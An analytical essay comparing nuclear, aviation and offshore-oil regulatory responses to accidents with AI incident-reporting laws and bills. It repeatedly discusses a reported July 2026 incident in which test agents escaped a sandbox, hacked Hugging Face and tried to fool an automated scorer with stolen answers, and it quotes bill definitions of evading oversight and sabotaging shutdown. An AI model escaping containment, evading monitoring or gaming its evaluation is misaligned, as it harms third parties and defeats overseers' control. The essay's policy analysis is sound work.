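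The most serious difference between armed forces and AI regulators is probably speed. Rosen's quickest peacetime case took 21 years, while Amodei fears a far worse attack within a year. A regulator can't wait for a generation of junior staff to be promoted, so it will have to hire or borrow people who already understand the new risks. That is closer to how armies change in wartime, when younger officers are promoted quickly because of heavy losses.

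Changing faster isn't a complete answer either. The historian Andrew Bacevich, whom Gallo quotes, thought the US Army changed direction so often that it couldn't keep up, which produced confusion rather than improvement. Companies also need time to build systems that comply with a rule. If a regulator rewrote its rules every few months, the rules might keep up with AI while companies never finished complying with any version.

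## What regulators did after nuclear accidents and other disasters

Regulators of American nuclear power have one of the longest records of revising their rules after something went wrong. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### A list of accidents to withstand

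Early reactor designers had few accidents to learn from, so they planned for hypothetical ones. A design-basis accident is one that the rules require a plant to withstand. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short history of nuclear risk assessment, gives the examples of a major rupture of the cooling system and the stoppage of a main pump. Designers had to plan for losing outside electricity, which engineers thought credible, but not for a meteor strike. They made these choices by judgment, without calculating the odds.

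The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found a serious flaw in how regulators and the industry had planned for accidents. They had studied what they considered the worst possible equipment failure, a break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water, and assumed that if a plant could handle that, nobody needed to worry much about smaller accidents. But a large break happens so fast that machines must respond automatically, while a small leak can go on for hours and its outcome may depend on what the control room operators do.

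Applicants for a license also only had to analyze accidents in which a single component failed. The Kemeny Commission found that NRC reviewers concentrated on equipment labeled "safety-related", and that the labels could be absurd. At Three Mile Island, neither a relief valve nor the block valve behind it had the label, in each case because the other valve was there.

General Electric (GE) had already argued in the 1960s that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The AEC had some reason to distrust the argument, because GE built reactors and wanted looser requirements for containment buildings in return for more reliable cooling systems.

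Regulators at this stage planned for a hypothetical accident, a huge pipe break, rather than a past one. That accident suited engineers who were good at designing automatic equipment, much as the imaginary enemy that American airmen planned against in the 1930s suited their weapons.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned for seven hours. It affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety, and operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely. The plant had backup systems, but some of their cables ran close together, so one fire could disable several systems at once.

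Bartel writes that the fire fundamentally changed how the NRC dealt with fire protection. In 1980 the agency required plants to separate the cables of backup systems by distance or fire-resistant barriers. A rule fitted closely to the event might have banned candles near cables, but the NRC's rule would work just as well against a fire started by a short circuit. It therefore meets the trigger condition for fixation but not the copying condition.

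### A study that ranked small leaks first

The AEC had meanwhile commissioned a different way of preparing for accidents. Probabilistic risk assessment means estimating the chance of many accident sequences, including ones never seen, from the failure rates of their parts. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail for the reactor to suffer damage, and multiply:

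frequency of a sequence = (how often the first event happens) × (chance that the safety systems then fail)

Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and the automatic cooling then fails one time in 1,000. This sequence damages a reactor once in 10 million years. Now suppose a small leak happens once in 500 years, and operators mistakenly turn off the cooling one time in 100. That sequence happens once in 50,000 years, or 200 times as often, although a small leak sounds much less alarming. These figures are invented, but they show how a calculation can contradict an engineer's sense of what matters.

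Multiplying the failure probabilities of safety systems is valid only if each probability accounts for what has already failed. If two pumps each fail one time in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both will fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures come from bad maintenance that disables both pumps, both will fail about one time in 1,000. The Browns Ferry fire was a shared cause of this kind.

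Regulators had good reasons to distrust estimates of accident probability. Wellock reports that in the 1960s one estimate for the AEC was no more than one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, while the most pessimistic figure in another was one in 100 million years. GE later claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance were less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

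The AEC tried again because of a request from Senator Mike Gravel, not because of an accident. Gravel asked to see an unpublished report with alarming estimates of accident damage, and the AEC refused but promised a new study. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to lead it. The study took about three years, involved nearly 60 experts, and was published in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

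Rasmussen's team found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on, and could have the same consequences. The team also identified a total loss of electric power as an important danger. Overall, it estimated that accidents were more frequent than experts had expected, but that most would be less harmful.

The study's summary greatly overstated the certainty of its findings. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Hal Lewis criticized the study for understating the uncertainties and for dealing badly with fires, earthquakes and human error. But the group strongly endorsed the method and pointed to small leaks and human error as weak points in the NRC's regulations. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

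The study ranked the risks correctly, although its critics were right about the total. To estimate total risk, analysts need to find every important accident sequence and get all the numbers roughly right. To decide whether small leaks deserve more attention than large ones, they need only compare two groups of sequences, and the answer may not change even if the estimate for each group is off by a factor of five. The NRC could have rejected the total and still acted on the ranking. According to the Kemeny Commission, the NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed plant designs.

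### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. The emergency cooling system came on, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor. They apparently concluded that the reactor had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency cooling. Nothing serious happened, because the plant was running at only 9 percent of full power and somebody closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

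Four people recognized the danger. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could quite possibly have damaged the fuel, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official warned in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent an analysis of the problem to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. An NRC inspector raised it inside the agency in 1978, made no progress for about five months, and then went directly to two of the NRC's commissioners. They met the inspector one week before the accident at Three Mile Island and thought the complaint deserved a closer look.

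That accident began at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, in Pennsylvania. Again, a relief valve stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressurizer and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor's core was out of the water for long periods, and the fuel was badly damaged.

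The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation. One projection was that the radiation would cause 0.7 cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer from other causes. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor.

Davis-Besse was an almost perfect precursor to Three Mile Island. If the operators at Three Mile Island had left the emergency cooling alone, the stuck valve would not have damaged the core.

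### Why the warnings got lost

The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC collected an enormous amount of information about how plants were running but had no system for searching it for signs of danger. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized the NRC for this in 1978. The NRC's main offices also rarely shared information. Staff in several offices had noticed that the water level could mislead operators, but the matter "fell between the cracks".

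The NRC made things worse by listing the Davis-Besse event as a "valve malfunction" in its publication and leaving out the operators' interference with the cooling. A company that read the publication carefully might have checked its valves without retraining anyone. The NRC also classified problems that affected many plants as "generic." Once a problem had this label, the agency could license a new plant without solving it, and some remained unresolved for years.

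Companies had little reason to report safety problems. Doing so might lead to stricter and more expensive rules, and it was not clear whether the plant's owner or the manufacturer would pay. OpenAI's early warnings about its agents got lost in much the same way before the July 2026 attack.

The Kemeny Commission thought that years without harm to the public had turned a belief that nuclear plants were safe enough into a conviction. But that safety record was too short to rule out an unacceptably high accident rate. By 1979 American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years. If serious accidents happened on average once in 133 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 400. With the 72 reactors then operating, that rate would mean a serious accident about every two years.

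The Kemeny Commission was careful not to simply recommend more rules. The existing rules were so complex that companies and the NRC spent immense effort on compliance and came to equate it with safety. The Commission concluded that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable", and that the most important changes were in attitudes.

### Orders that changed in July

The NRC acted fast after the Three Mile Island accident and contradicted itself. It immediately told operators never to override automatic safety systems, but soon modified that instruction. On April 5 it ordered every plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor to keep at least two of the main coolant pumps running if the emergency cooling came on. On July 26 it told them to shut the pumps down. In August its inspection office listed the Three Mile Island operators' failure to shut their pumps down sooner as a possible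 violation.

The NRC issued the first order in response to one accident, before anybody fully understood it. The order took 112 days to reverse, and it might have made a second accident in that period worse. The NRC could reverse it with another order, but a statute based on the first explanation of the July 2026 attack would have been harder to correct.

### Would the new rules have stopped a flood?

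The longer-term response was much broader. An NRC task force counted about 120 actions per plant. A 1980 inquiry had also recommended that the agency extend its list of design-basis accidents and rely heavily on quantitative risk analysis. The NRC followed this advice only in part. It encouraged companies to use the new methods to look for weaknesses and to write guidelines for accidents in which the core was already damaged, but it required neither at existing plants.

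The Fukushima accident is a good test of those rules, although the plant was under Japanese regulation. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity. The reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as they should have. About 40 minutes later, a series of tsunami waves hit the plant. The highest was more than 14 meters, about 8 meters above what the plant could withstand. Five of the six units lost all alternating current. Three reactors lost cooling, the first after several hours, the second after about 36 hours and the third after about 71 hours, and their cores melted. Operators saved two other units by connecting them to a single air-cooled generator that still worked.

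Japanese investigators later found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 meters could reach the site, so the failure was foreseeable.

The American rules dealt fairly well with one part of this accident. WASH-1400 identified the danger of a total loss of alternating current in 1975, and the NRC followed up in 1988 by requiring plants to be able to survive one. The rule anticipated the danger, since no American reactor had melted for that reason. But the rule required most plants to cope for only four or eight hours, and the NRC did not hold the equipment to its usual quality standards.

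The floods themselves were a weaker point. A 1971 rule required plants to withstand the most severe floods on record for their area, with a margin to allow for short or inaccurate records. The margin matters a great deal. If each year's worst flood is independent of the others and the climate does not change, every year is equally likely to hold the record, so:

chance of a new record while the plant runs = (years of operation) ÷ (years of records + years of operation)

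If flood records cover 100 years and a plant runs for the next 40, the chance that it will face a flood larger than any on record is 40 ÷ 140, or about 29%. A plant designed for the largest recorded flood, with no added margin, would not be protected against a larger one.

The task force found that how well American plants followed this rule depended on when they got their licenses. At some sites, two reactors side by side had different flood protection. Some plants relied too heavily on sandbags and temporary walls, and plants on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts had no tsunami analysis in their licenses. The NRC had meant to include tsunamis in its 1977 flood guidance but never finished the work. Fixation on Three Mile Island may help explain why the gap lasted, though the task force doesn't make that argument. It can't explain why the guidance left tsunamis out, because the accident happened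 two years later.

Another rule might have helped, though it was written in response to a different threat. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC made every plant plan how to keep its fuel cool if a fire or explosion destroyed a large area of the site. The task force listed these plans among the things an American plant could use in an accident like Fukushima. Although the attacks prompted the rule, the NRC wrote it to address the damage to a plant rather than hijacked aircraft specifically.

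The task force, made up of the NRC's own staff, concluded that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that the plants could safely keep running. But it bluntly called the agency's rules a "patchwork". The NRC said in its press release that it had built up its approach "piece-by-piece over the decades". It had added requirements as each new issue arose without changing the original list of design-basis events.

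Nuclear regulation seems to have been built only partly around the last accident. The rules after 1979 covered much more than stuck valves. The weakness was that the NRC addressed each newly discovered problem but seldom checked older plants against what it had since learned.

The main lesson of the National Research Council's two-year study, *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), was that plant owners and regulators must actively look for new information about hazards and act on it, according to World Nuclear News' *US report urges focus on 'extreme' events*. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the study committee's observation that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all began with events outside the design basis, the set of events a plant is designed to withstand. The committee took this as evidence that the design-basis approach was inadequate.

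That evidence is weaker than it looks, because even an excellent list would produce the same pattern. If plants can withstand every accident on the list, any accident that does happen will be one the list omits. The evidence does show that a regulator with a good list will be surprised by whatever it leaves out, so the more successful the rules are, the less the next accident will resemble the ones the regulator planned for.

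### Real change and cosmetic change

Nuclear power might be unusual, so comparing it with other industries is useful. *Policy shock* covers ten cases from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, in which responses ranged from structural reform to measures that disguised inaction.

In the talk *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) suggests that the response to a crisis is more likely to be significant if the government had already invested in reforms that opponents blocked. It also helps if the harm is severe, with obvious victims and villains, and if people feel that it could happen to them. A persuasive story about the cause matters too, as does a run of similar events, which adds to the pressure and gives officials time to improve their ideas. The July 2026 attack was not severe, since it hurt nobody, but the later break-ins by other companies' models fit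 the pattern of repeated events well.

Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes a mostly cosmetic response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010 an explosion on the oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the money. Critics said it could not regulate drilling properly while doing the other two jobs. A month after the explosion, the Interior Secretary ordered the agency split into three.

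The split changed little in practice. The tax collectors had already been working separately. The new leasing and safety bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system, and an official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Before the spill, members of Congress had proposed several ways to reorganize the agency, mostly to improve tax collection, but none of their bills would have split it up. Those proposals didn't fit how people explained the disaster, so the government split the agency instead.

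Carrigan's figures show that Congress and the press paid attention only briefly. Congress held one hearing that dealt substantially with offshore regulation in the 14 years before the spill, then 13 in 2010, seven in 2011 and three in 2012. The number of articles on offshore oil and gas in two leading newspapers rose from 20 in March 2010 to more than 200 in May, and was close to normal by August. Carrigan sees some value in the symbolic reform because it satisfied the demand for action without committing the government to a policy the public would soon stop supporting. Dickinson and Frazier, who worry about AI laws that nobody can undo, might agree, but symbolic reform may also leave rig workers at risk of another accident.

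Serious change takes much longer. Balleisen says it often takes a decade or more, because people need time to work out what caused a crisis and then to design and carry out a policy. The nuclear record is similar:

| Danger | Warning or event | NRC response | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor fails to shut down when it should | A consultant's warning, 1969 | Special rule, about 1984 | 15 years |
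| Fire disables backup systems | Browns Ferry, 1975 | Fire rule, 1980 | 5 years |
| Total loss of alternating current | WASH-1400, 1975 | Blackout rule, 1988 | 13 years |
| Tsunami | Unfinished guidance, 1977 | New review standards, 2007 | 30 years |

The shortest gap followed an actual accident, which supports the view that incidents speed things up. But four cases can't prove it.

If the public loses interest within a year or two and a good rule takes ten, officials will write most of the rule after that interest has faded. That probably reduces the pressure to copy the incident's details, but it also leaves companies as the main group still paying attention. The NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but industry opposition delayed the requirement, and operators at Three Mile Island lacked some of the readings they needed.

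### Why accident-by-accident learning works in aviation

Commercial flying is the strongest case for learning from one accident at a time. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years.

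In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's, a failure like the one after Davis-Besse. In 1976 the government opened a confidential system through which pilots and controllers at any airline could report near misses. The system was not limited to the kind of mistake that caused the crash, so it could also pick up unrelated problems.

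Several conditions helped the transport industry learn from accidents. Small failures are common, so investigators don't have to wait for a disaster. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada receives about 3,200 reports a year of accidents and incidents in aviation, shipping, rail and pipelines, according to its *Investigation process*. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so a lesson from one crash applies to thousands of planes. A crash usually kills at most a few hundred people, which is terrible but leaves the industry able to learn from it.

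In Canada, courts and employers can't use the board's findings to punish anyone, so people have less to fear from talking to its investigators. The investigators also don't work for the regulator. Wings reports that Canada's regulator investigated air accidents itself until the 1980s, when the country followed the advice of an inquiry that began in 1979.

Better engines, radar and simulators also made flying safer, so learning from accidents explains only part of the fall in deaths. Aviation regulators can also miss a precursor. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators warned pilots but let the planes keep flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after the same software activated. The two crashes killed 346 people.

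AI meets some of aviation's conditions. Developers run a huge number of agents, which make many small mistakes, and one model may serve millions of customers, so a fix can spread quickly. But companies replace their models every few months, while an airliner stays in service for decades, so the lesson from one model may be out of date before anyone writes it down. Taking nine years to halve the risk would also be far too slow if Amodei is right about the next year.

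### Crises that led nowhere

All this evidence has a selection problem. *Policy shock* examines cases in which regulation typically did change after a crisis, because its editors wanted to know how regulators respond rather than whether they do. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen et al., 2017), the book's concluding chapter, acknowledges this and suggests that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. It also points to a major reform that no crisis prompted, the 1990 program to reduce acid rain.

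So the volume can describe the kinds of rules that follow disasters but can't show how often rules follow. If a researcher picked ten cases where governments had made real changes, those cases would look the same whether governments made such changes after 30% of crises or 90%. For the question of fixation, the missing cases could matter in either direction. Some governments may have ignored a disaster entirely, while others may have passed a sensible general rule that no one chose to write about.

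The Davis-Besse story has the same problem. It stands out from thousands of event reports because Three Mile Island followed. Some other reports probably contained equally worried memos about things that never happened, and an agency that acted on all of them might have had no time for anything else. The case against the NRC is still strong, since four people in three organizations raised the same concern and WASH-1400 had already ranked small leaks as a leading danger. A fair test of how well regulators use warnings would take a random sample of the reports and trace what happened after each one.

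## Which AI laws followed an incident, and what each covers

The NRC wrote many of its rules in response to events at real plants. American lawmakers had much less experience to draw on when they wrote rules for the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws before the July 2026 attack, and the best-known federal bill to appear afterwards was written before either company's announcement. Political bargaining and borrowed wording explain more of the large gaps in these laws than any incident does.

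### California's four kinds of incident

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on powerful models that was stricter than the later SB 53, and then convened a group of experts. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was an attempt to put that advice into law. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

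The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a "framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and then follow it. Every frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

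1. Someone gets into, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

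A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. If a criminal gang copied a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

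Arnold and Llerena went through this list soon after OpenAI's disclosure and concluded that the July attack might fit none of it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which leaves only deception. That category has several conditions, and an event must meet all of them:

- **Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. On another reading, they simply used every available means to solve the task.
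- **The exception for tests.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and apparently never planned for an attack on a real company. The exception therefore probably doesn't apply.
- **Higher catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model make its possible harm larger, and an attack with little damage and no injuries is a long way from 50 deaths.

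METR's later findings make the deception easier to argue, since the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. It's still unclear whether an automatic scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". Amodei's warning about what a more capable group of agents could do would also help show a higher risk. But OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so any report was due by August 4, three weeks before METR published.

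The state wouldn't have learned much from a report anyway, because a report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took, and whether the company had seen anything similar before. An honest answer to the last question would have included the warnings of May and June.

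### What bargaining removed

An earlier version of SB 53 covered more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. These gaps came from legislators giving up provisions to win votes, rather than from planning for only one kind of failure.

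SB 53 came close to describing what happened at OpenAI less than ten months later. A large developer's framework must deal with risks from the company's own internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". But the company decides what to do about those risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about them. It could also abandon a promise by publishing an updated framework. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

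### Two states that borrowed the wording

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's bill became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's version because it required companies to have reasonable safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but negotiated a replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the earlier article and substituted one close to California's. The substitute requires developers to describe their practices in detail but sets no standard for those practices. It also shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

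Illinois enacted its law on July 6, 2026, five days before the attack began (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), though the law firm Latham & Watkins gives July 7. Unlike the other two laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires independent audits. From 2028, large developers must pay an auditor every year to check whether they follow the law and their own frameworks, and to assess their internal controls. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company. Such an audit doesn't depend on guessing the next failure, and a good one might notice that on-call staff had let a test continue after finding an unexplained message board. However, the company may restrict note-taking and redact the published report.

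All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. This makes compliance easier, but any event left out of one definition is left out of all three. Only California's law was in force in July, according to a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Europe's "serious incident"

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, so a product launch shaped it more than an accident did. Providers of the most capable models must report a "serious incident" without undue delay. The term covers an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

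- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The July attack probably meets none of these, unless the agents took personal data or a court counts the damage to Hugging Face as serious. The thresholds are much lower than California's, since one death is enough, but the definition still applies only after harm has occurred. The Act also excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale at the time, but OpenAI's other model wasn't.

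A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, goes further by calling for a report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU can share what it learns with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American officials might therefore hear about some incidents from the EU before they hear from a US state.

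### What Congress had already drafted

At least three federal proposals date from June 2026, the month before the attack. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a long bill that also covers matters such as employment forecasts for occupations exposed to AI. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026). It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, which would probably suspend much of what California, New York and Illinois had just passed. A smaller bill, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (House Science Committee), would set up a voluntary national database of AI flaws.

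Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the third on June 25 (GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) gives the official record). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models pose significant risks. Their developers would then have seven days to report any of the following:

- a model trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems
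- theft of weights, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success
- capabilities that could seriously speed up cyberattacks, weapons development or AI research itself
- a near miss that only luck or an outsider prevented from becoming serious
- anything else the Secretary adds by regulation

This bill would very probably have covered the July attack. It exempts behavior that a test was designed to bring out, but only if the model isn't in production and the behavior doesn't indicate what the model would do in normal use. The bill might also have covered the early warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. If the law had been in force and the model had been on the Secretary's list, a report would have been due by about June 7, nearly five weeks before the attack. The Commerce Department might not have acted on the report, as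 the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse suggests.

Moran's bill would also protect companies that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate that developer, except to deal with risks to national security or public safety. Canada protects its accident investigations in a similar way. The exception in Moran's bill is broad, though, and companies may not trust the protection until a court has ruled on it.

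### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, formally introduced a second bill. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to two recent incidents, the Hugging Face attack and the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities.

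The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The sponsors therefore can't have based this text on the attack. The export dispute may have influenced it more, since the bill would give the government a power designed for what the Commerce Department had done awkwardly. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Lieu cited both the attack and the export dispute as reasons for urgency. As Kingdon's theory predicts, the proposal was already written when the policy window opened.

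The bill would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of these events:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down
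- unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to slow, suspend or shut down the model. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

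Most of these categories don't require harm, so the list is much broader than California's. But the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July attack began in a structured test. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill puts no such limit on "other structured testing".

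There is good reason to exempt tests, because companies often provoke bad behavior from their models to study it, and having to report every case might discourage them. The state laws and Moran's earlier bill handle this better by exempting only behavior that the test was meant to bring out. So Moran's bill, which came more than two weeks before the attack, covers it more clearly than the later bill, which its sponsors presented as a response to the attack.

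A working kill switch would also have done little in July, because the attack had wound down eight days before OpenAI knew its agents were behind it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time if its staff had understood what was happening. A switch also wouldn't help against a stolen model, which runs on the thief's computers.

The bill became H.R. 9917 and went to committee, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu said in August that further hacks by AI agents had made the bill more urgent, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Moran's reporting bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January 2027 has to start again.

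### Proposals after the attack

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. As Reason described it in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The July attack made such a bill easier to propose, but in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had already called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

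President Trump preferred voluntary measures. An executive order from June 2026, again before the attack, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On September 29, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

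The Accord's auditors should start about a year earlier than those under the Illinois law, which is a large advantage. But a signatory can drop out without breaking any law. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies must hire their auditors a month before anyone sets the audit standards.

### Laws that followed a victim

Legislators have responded to particular cases in which AI harmed someone the public could identify. The clearest example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on intimate images that was enacted on May 19, 2025, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz had introduced it in 2024 after hearing from the family of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and other girls into fake nudes. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent,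 whether real or fake, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It reaches beyond the case that prompted it, covering adults as well as children and images made by any method.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, is more closely tied to the cases behind it. Its supporters included Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Operators must have a procedure to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. For users they know to be minors, operators must also give regular reminders that the chatbot is a machine and take steps against sexually explicit material.

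These duties are sensible, but chatbots can also encourage people to hurt others, and this was foreseeable in 2025. In 2021 a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after a companion chatbot encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. SB 243 has no matching duty for threats to other people, so it comes closer to fixation on the last incident than any other law here. Ordinary negligence law might still cover such a case.

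### The laws and proposals compared

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What came before it | Main requirement | Would it cover the July attack? | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force | A veto and an expert report | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Arguably not | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar debate; wording from California | As California, with faster reports | Arguably not | New state office can add reporting duties |
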